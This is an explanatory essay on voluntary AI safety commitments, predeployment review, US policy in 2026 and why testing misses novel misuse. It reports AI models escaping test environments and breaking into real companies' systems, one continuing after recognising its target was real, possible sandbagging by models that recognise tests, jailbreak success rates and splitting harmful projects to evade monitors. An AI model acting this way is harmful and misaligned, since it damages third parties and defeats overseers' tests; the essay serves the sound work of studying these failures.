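# The limits of voluntary AI safety measures against new kinds of misuse and state programmes

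## What have AI companies promised, and against which dangers?

AI safety commitments are promises by AI companies about how they will test, guard and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The promises respond to a worry that such a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological or chemical weapon. Most are a form of self-governance, in which companies set the rules themselves, or agree to them with one another or with a government, and face no legal penalty for breaking them. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by a power to stop the conduct. The European Union and some American states have binding rules on frontier AI, but the US Congress has passed none.

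Companies rely mainly on two practices, safeguards and predeployment review. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. In predeployment review, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then uses the results to decide whether and how to release it. Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release, as Cameron recounted in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026).

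The other practice, coordinated disclosure, comes from software security, where it is also called responsible disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes only after they have had time to act. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into machine addresses. He told the main software suppliers privately, they issued their fixes together that July, and he planned to explain the flaw publicly a month later. An embargo is a waiting period like this, in which someone holds back a finding or a whole model so that defenders can prepare.

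### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for researching safety and sharing findings.

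In October 2023, President Biden gave the testing some legal force with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

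The most demanding promise dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework that names the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so just before the summit. All three have a similar basic design. The company writes threat models, which describe who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. It then decides which abilities would make those harms realistic, tests new models for them, and adds safeguards when a model is close to having them.

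These frameworks are still central to how the companies govern themselves, but each company can rewrite its own, and all three have done so. A company can also still release a model that crosses a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

Meanwhile, the government's role shrank to agreements with individual developers. On 5 May 2026 its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites these agreements as the background to its proposals. The president took the next steps.

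### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after recently backing away from an earlier version. Cameron described the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, and traced the earlier version partly to the alarm over Mythos. The shift is real, but the order asks companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure. Several agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government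 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Those partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, against attack.

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and it sets no minimum interval between that release and the public launch. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release. The length was negotiated; the rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

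The order also contains a government version of coordinated disclosure. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, that would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. Companies take part voluntarily here too. Under a separate clause, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

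The order has two main limits. The first is that the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that gave real help with a pathogen could fall outside the order altogether. The legal journal Just Security still considered hacking ability a sound basis for a regulatory threshold, because it is testable and far less contested than whether a model could help build a bioweapon. The second limit is that review is not mandatory, which Just Security considered the main flaw. The news site The Next Web pointed out that companies can therefore opt out if they are racing to ship products or see review as a commercial disadvantage.

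### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order left the details to a framework, due within 60 days. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic had disclosed the week before that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

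On 4 August officials took staff from selected companies through the document. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Axios found that those present could not scan or photograph it, so even the companies that took part have been working largely from memory.

On 9 September a coalition of more than 25 groups from left and right asked for the release of the White House framework for testing AI models, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A day later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it was still unpublished. There appears to be no later report of a release, but a lack of press coverage is weak evidence of whether it has been published.

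Everything known about the contents comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither of those conditions is clearly defined. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several agencies share the review and encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. By September, sources were telling Axios that it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would examine its model. The final copy also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

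Vagueness about which models count might matter less if the government dealt with developers instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation had recommended that in May, arguing that a frontier system's abilities come from the combination of the model, the software around it and the computing power behind it. Secrecy about the terms is harder to excuse. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept to terms they have not read. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) pointed out. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a fear in the industry that firms without a briefing will not opt in because they know too little about the terms.

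The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers can neither withdraw nor monitor the downloaded copies. Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that such models did not yet match the top American products. That makes the exemption easier to defend at release, but less so over time, because downloaded copies stay in use even if the rules change.

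### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the president's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Each company undertook to put in place four layers of control, which WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out in detail:

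1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
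4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord is sensible as corporate design, and it is broader than the June order because it covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking. But the published accounts mention no penalty for a company that falls short, no body to enforce the accord, and no deadline. A company that never hired an auditor would therefore break no law, and it could always say that it still planned to hire one. The reporting line also ends at the company's own board. The accounts include nothing like the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risks could not be brought below a threshold.

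Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). But the signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

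### Whom the promises have to stop

Companies can counter misuse by withholding something the misuser needs or by threatening something they would hate to lose. How well either works depends on who the misuser is, so it helps to rank the possible misusers.

The least capable actor is the lone user with a grievance or a scheme, who has little specialist skill and depends heavily on a capable model to supply it. This person also risks losing their account and even their liberty. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a serious threat to anyone within reach of the police. A refusal, a ban and a credible prospect of arrest may well be enough to stop a lone user.

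A criminal group has money, some expertise and a business to protect. It can lose income, equipment and members, though the risk is smaller if it works from a country that will not extradite them. A banned account is a routine setback for such a group, which can open another or switch to an open-weight model. It would prefer the best commercial model but can usually manage without it.

The next type is the state-backed user, a group that works for a government and uses a company's AI service, usually under a false identity. Its members have little to fear from foreign prosecutors as long as they stay at home. They do risk losing their secrecy, because a company that spots them can close their accounts and expose the operation. They use the service because it is good and convenient, and they may have other tools if they lose access. But the company can watch them while they use it, which gives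 it some power over them.

The state programme is at the top. It is a government's own effort to build AI, cyber or weapons capabilities, with its own staff, money and legal cover. It does not depend on an AI company's service. It may still want the companies' capabilities, and it can copy some of them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. But closing an account does not stop a programme that runs on the government's own computers. Measures such as sanctions, export controls or retaliation might influence a government, but they are for other governments to impose.

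The American framework was never meant for this top level. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Another source said the framework works on companies that want the US government's favour, and "China doesn't care about that." Some critics think it may even help Chinese developers, because it burdens closed American models but not open ones.

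The ladder sorts people by their means, but harms can also be sorted by whether they were already in a threat model. Reviewers can write tests for known dangers, which are already in one, as they do for hacking or help with dangerous pathogens. Novel misuse is a harmful use that was in no threat model when the AI model was reviewed. It need not be ingenious, and may look obvious a week later, but it is novel because nobody was testing for it. Lists of dangers often grow only after the event. Mascellino noted that the accord's clause about models hacking into systems came after three of the signatories disclosed that their own models had reached beyond their test environments. Those were failures of control rather than misuse, but a list of misuses can lag behind events in the same way.

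A lone user may discover a harm that no reviewer imagined, so companies would have to foresee new kinds of misuse in time to prevent them. A state programme may pursue a harm that every reviewer already expects, in which case the challenge is to deter the state. A company might be good at one of these tasks and hopeless at the other, so the evidence on voluntary measures has to be examined separately for each.

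## How does predeployment review work, and what has it caught?

Predeployment review has six steps. Reviewers write a threat model, choose a measurable proxy for the harm, draw out the model's full ability, compare the result with a threshold set in advance, attack the safeguards, and decide on release. The steps overlap, and reviewers repeat some of them for each new version of the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its reviews of the two models illustrate most of these steps.

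### From threat model to release decision

The company writes the threat model, which determines what everyone else looks for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (helping to build more capable AI).

Reviewers cannot test most of these harms directly, because that would mean, for example, letting a volunteer try to start an epidemic. They use substitute tasks instead, such as answering hard questions about laboratory work or hacking into a fictional company. The developer supplies some of these tasks, and contractors or government institutes supply others. A good score is informative only to the extent that the task resembles the real harm, and reviewers usually have to judge how close the resemblance is.

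Testers next measure what the model can do at its best. They switch off the safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability that a jailbreak might expose, and they supply tools, time and computing power. OpenAI gave the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without any biological safeguards and suggested ways to get the most out of it. SecureBio kept control of its methods, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

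OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that such a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra did this, but the possibility makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks those skills.

The company then compares the results with its threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. These criteria have no numerical cutoffs, so the company has to interpret them. In August OpenAI decided that it could not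 rule out the Critical level for the model it was about to call GPT-6 Astra. It was right to treat doubt as a reason for more protection, although nothing outside the company required it to.

Next, testers attack the safeguards that users will face. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. The company also monitors accounts and makes the model refuse more requests from those it considers risky. According to its safety overview, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds before release and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

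The company also makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outside testers cannot overrule them. Contractors depend on the developer for access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, so it can report a danger but cannot block a release. American officials cannot block one under the June order either.

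### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest test and the easiest to repeat. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get. Question sets are better at ruling out danger than establishing it, because a model that fails them probably cannot guide anyone through the work, but one that passes might still be little use to a novice with no laboratory experience. Once models score almost three times as high as experts, a few more points also provide little information about the risk.

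In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and try to get dangerous help from it. SecureBio's virologists did this by hand with several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. An expert can follow up a suspicious answer, notice a subtle error and judge whether advice would work in practice, none of which a fixed list of questions allows. But the results depend heavily on who asks and for how long, which makes models hard to compare. Even if a team of experts finds no way past the safeguards in two weeks, a larger group may find one in an afternoon.

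Trials that compare people with and without the model come closest to measuring how much it adds to what someone could do with a search engine. Researchers divide volunteers at random, give one group the model, and compare how well both groups do on a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind in 2024 with 100 participants and GPT-4, and found differences too small to be statistically significant. A trial that small can miss an effect that would matter. Such trials are also expensive, and slow enough that the company may have a much better model by the time the results are in.

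Other tests ask the model to carry out a long task itself. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and some of the model's versions beat the published results. In cybersecurity, early tests used capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a player breaks into a machine to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on to larger simulations, known as cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and hardly represented defenders who watch for intruders.

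Contractors run similar tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on the hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A range with levels no model has reached is valuable because it leaves room to measure the next model. AISI thought it had built such a range too.

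### The Zero Energy tests

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges but didn't in this one, so the model had to discover its own way in. The model started with access to the network but no login details, and its goal was to take administrative control of the research systems.

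AISI ran three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The costs and times below come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
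| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and headline writers understandably favoured that result. People had spent five months building the range, and some reports compared that with the model's five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. AISI did not time human attackers on the same network.

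A mistake in the test network's configuration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder who had already gained some access would. The result is strong evidence that the models can move through a defended network once inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

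The network was also easier than a real one in some respects. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one built-in Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, so there was less to search but also less to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. These caveats are not enough to dismiss 23 successes in 23 completed runs, which AISI considers a lower bound on the models' abilities.

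Models are also improving quickly at simulated attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By November, two models succeeded in every attempt on a harder network. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder that network is, so the scores on the two networks cannot be compared directly.

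AISI tested a prerelease version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and OpenAI launched the model four days later, on the 17th. AISI probably tested GPT-6 Astra only after its release. It built its harder ranges after the April result, and five months of work would have taken it to September, when that model came out.

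AISI's results support OpenAI's Critical rating, but there is no good evidence that they changed the release. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that after AISI's test it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier hacking requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. This doesn't establish that the test led to those measures. Four days is a short time to design new safeguards, and OpenAI had been preparing for a model of this kind since August.

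### The case for review

A better documented example comes from biology. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and tested how it handled requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. OpenAI protects against such requests by training the model to refuse them and by using separate filters to block dangerous conversations. With the filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the requests in this test, whereas earlier models in testing had refused all of them.

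SecureBio reported this on 30 October. A week later it received updated versions, and the model now refused every request even without the filters. Users would probably not have noticed the original weakness, because the filters had blocked all the requests. But a jailbreak can get past a filter, and a company may turn filters off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals matter too. The fix was tested on the same requests that had exposed the weakness, so it is unclear how the model would treat slightly different ones. The review still served its purpose, because an outsider found a specific weakness and the developer fixed it 11 days before the public release.

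OpenAI itself also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. In September, it had told reporters that GPT-6 Astra needed additional safety measures before launch (AsiaOne, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic also restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview after testing the model's hacking ability.

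Predeployment review is valuable mainly because it lets a company have refusals, filters and monitoring ready on the day a model is released, rather than adding them after people have been harmed. This matters most against lone users, who depend most on the model. Where a danger is known and there is a decent test for it, review can also show whether the danger is growing. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on the same network was more informative than any argument about what AI might do would have been.

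Predeployment review helps governments even when they cannot block a release. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That warning can help them prepare even for attackers who use other companies' models, which OpenAI's safeguards don't cover. But AISI published the results two weeks after the launch, so most organisations heard the warning when the model was already in use.

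### Danger before release

A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, so a review timed to the public launch can come after the danger has begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It compared the usual approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because an unsold car is no threat to anybody.

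METR described three ways a model could cause harm before it is deployed. Someone could steal the model and use it without the safeguards. Employees could misuse it, perhaps in secret. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but the model remains worth stealing for as long as the company keeps it.

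A government that steals a model avoids the refusals and account bans that reviewers tested. The company might learn from a test that its model is worth stealing, but if it learns this just before launch, thieves may already have had months to try.

METR accepted that testing models before release can prevent many harms and is probably necessary, but considered it insufficient. It recommended that companies also forecast abilities before training, test models before staff use them widely, secure them against theft, and disclose how they manage dangers inside the company. It compared AI with pathogen research and nuclear technology, where strict rules apply long before deployment.

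OpenAI's reports on both Astra models have a section on internal deployment, and the company applies similar controls to staff and customer use. This partly answers METR's complaint about secrecy, but when a report comes out on launch day, the public still learns about internal risks only after being exposed to them.

### When the tests did the damage

METR's list did not include harm caused by testing itself. The break-in at Hugging Face began when several OpenAI models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and found the three incidents it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

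All three took place in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring, as they normally do in such tests, and each went on to enter a real organisation's systems:

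- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company.
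- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything, and neither had Anthropic until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. A model had broken into outside systems during a safety test in January, and Anthropic did not know for about seven months. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

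On 4 August, the UK institute reported an incident of its own. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Better isolation would have prevented the accidents at Irregular, but some testers want a live connection because it makes an exercise more realistic.

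In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, in which the models had reasonably believed what they were told. It withdrew much of that defence on 9 September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their task recklessly. They found no sign of hidden goals or of attempts to conceal the attacks.

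The later diagnosis is more convincing because it rests on experiments, while the first relied largely on the models' own written reasoning. It also reflects worse on predeployment review, because recklessness is a fault in the model, which the tests are partly meant to find, rather than a fault in the test, like an open connection. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. When it later recreated part of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

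Removing a model's safeguards lets testers measure what it can really do, but it also means running the model at its most dangerous in an environment that somebody has to configure correctly. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. AISI also made a configuration error, in Zero Energy, but it had switched off internet access, so the models could not reach anything outside the test environment.

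Anthropic has since tightened its requirements for contractors and agreed to let METR investigate, with access to records and staff. It has also added a test that gives mixed signals about whether the setting is real and has no solution within the permitted limits. It had never run such a test before, and it expects that other gaps remain.

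## Why does predeployment review miss new kinds of misuse?

Nobody can write a test for a problem they haven't thought of, and the test that Anthropic had never run is an ordinary example. The same is true of misuse. If a threat model omits a harmful use, every test and filter based on that model will usually miss it too.

### The question nobody had asked

In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. "The thought had never previously struck us", the company's scientists later wrote in a paper with outside colleagues (summarised in King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

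To prepare the talk, they had their software look for poisons instead of medicines. It produced 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours on an ordinary computer, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, was unsettled by how closely the exercise resembled a normal day's work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. He and the chief executive wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and went no further.

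The company had always known about the ability, because anyone who develops medicines needs to recognise toxic compounds, but it had overlooked how the ability could be misused. Urbina and colleagues put this down partly to their training, which had not taught them to consider misuse, and added that machine-learning research did not require them to do so either.

AI companies now employ people to imagine misuse, so they should anticipate it better than a drug company did in 2020. But the drug company considered misuse only after an invitation from arms-control specialists, and an AI company that hires the same few contractors for every review will hear fewer questions of that kind.

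Academic research on synthetic biology was also slow to consider generative AI. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) reviewed 169 peer-reviewed papers relevant to synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and its governance. Only five papers, along with an editorial and a popular article, discussed the effects of generative AI. The review came out little more than a year after ChatGPT, so publication delays probably explain much of the gap. But a reviewer with two weeks before launch cannot wait for that research to be published.

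Monitoring after release has a similar problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which proposes a common test for systems that watch for misuse, treats the set of harmful intents as "unknowable in advance". A developer therefore cannot give a monitor a complete list of what to look for.

### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

Even a harm that reviewers foresaw can get past them if a user divides the forbidden project into requests that each have an innocent purpose, then puts the answers together elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for help with cover letters and interview questions, just as honest applicants do. State-backed hackers who used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025 also divided their work into innocent-looking tasks.

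Reviewers have difficulty catching misuse that is split among many conversations, and perhaps many accounts, because the evidence is the pattern across them. Before release, there are no such conversations or accounts to examine. Reviewers can simulate a project split up this way, but only if they have already thought of it.

A monitor can detect some divided projects from a single step. When an AI agent carries out the work, it often does something plainly harmful, such as obtaining someone's login details, several steps before the end. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore gives a monitor credit for flagging any of the steps. This is a fair way to score a monitor for hacking, where the intermediate steps are often crimes themselves, but it would not help much with the fake job applicants, whose individual requests were all unobjectionable.

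### The system changes after the review

Reviewers test a model at one moment, with particular tools and settings. The developer may later train it further, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters. Customers may fine-tune it (train it on their own data) or connect it to databases and specialised software. Any of these changes can add an ability or weaken a safeguard. Improvements can also quickly make a measurement out of date, as when OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals about a week after SecureBio's report.

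Combinations of tools are particularly hard to review because the developer of one component may never see the others. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) noted that none of the few small biosecurity studies then available had examined how combining AI tools changes the risk. Researchers were already connecting chatbots to specialised biological models and automated laboratories. SecureBio has since covered part of this gap by testing whether a general model can rebuild biological tools by itself.

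Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They used public documents and ordinary customer access to check whether an outsider could match the model on sale to the one in the safety report.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
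| Gives models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model on sale is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

Only Anthropic named the version it had tested, and some of its results on dangerous abilities came from other internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 used general model names and did not match them to the dated versions customers could choose. DeepSeek used a single model name for ten releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the public was using.

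*Silent Updates* measures disclosure, so it cannot show how much the models changed or whether the changes were dangerous. A company may retest every update without publishing the results. DeepSeek also listed its ten releases in its public release notes, so an attentive customer could have followed them. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. But the central finding does not depend on fine judgements, because the researchers looked for a counterexample among all nine companies and found none.

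Letting customers check that a model has not changed is technically fairly easy. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, does this by labelling each version with a code computed from its contents, and other companies could do something similar. Outsiders could also run their own tests after each update, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

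Companies also use updates to fix weaknesses after release, so a rule against changing a reviewed model would do more harm than good. The problem is updating a model without repeating the relevant tests.

### What a clean record proves

Users try far more things than testers do. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, and researchers later found that certain odd words made it talk nonsense, a harmless behaviour that its developer had not known about. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

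A little statistics gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that a safeguard fails in a proportion *p* of attempts, and that testers make *n* independent attempts. The chance that the safeguard holds every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

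After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, attackers would succeed 1,000 times in a million comparable attempts. The real number might be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests cannot rule out 1,000. To bring the upper limit down to one success in a million attempts, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. Many actual test records, such as OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra, already include failures.

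The calculation also makes review look more reliable than it is. It treats the tests as independent, but 3,000 rewordings of the same few ideas provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate ideas. It assumes that users resemble testers, but real attackers learn from their failures, and once one of them finds something that works, others can copy it, so the next thousand attempts might all succeed.

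For novel misuse there is a more basic objection. Let *w* be the proportion of attempts that belong to a kind nobody tested, and *q* the failure rate for that kind. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*

Tests that find no successful misuse put an upper limit on *p*, the success rate for familiar kinds of attempt, but *q*, the rate for the untested kind, could be anything from 0 to 1. If 100 of a million attempts are of the untested kind, the test results are equally compatible with none of them succeeding and with all 100 succeeding, and even one success would be too many if the harm were grave enough. Another million tests of the familiar kinds would not reduce this uncertainty.

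Before release, reviewers cannot draw their tests at random from everything users will later try, because none of that use has happened yet. If they could, the 0.1% limit would apply to all misuse, foreseen or not. Even then, a kind of misuse that made up one attempt in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of never appearing among 3,000 tests.

### Models that recognise a test

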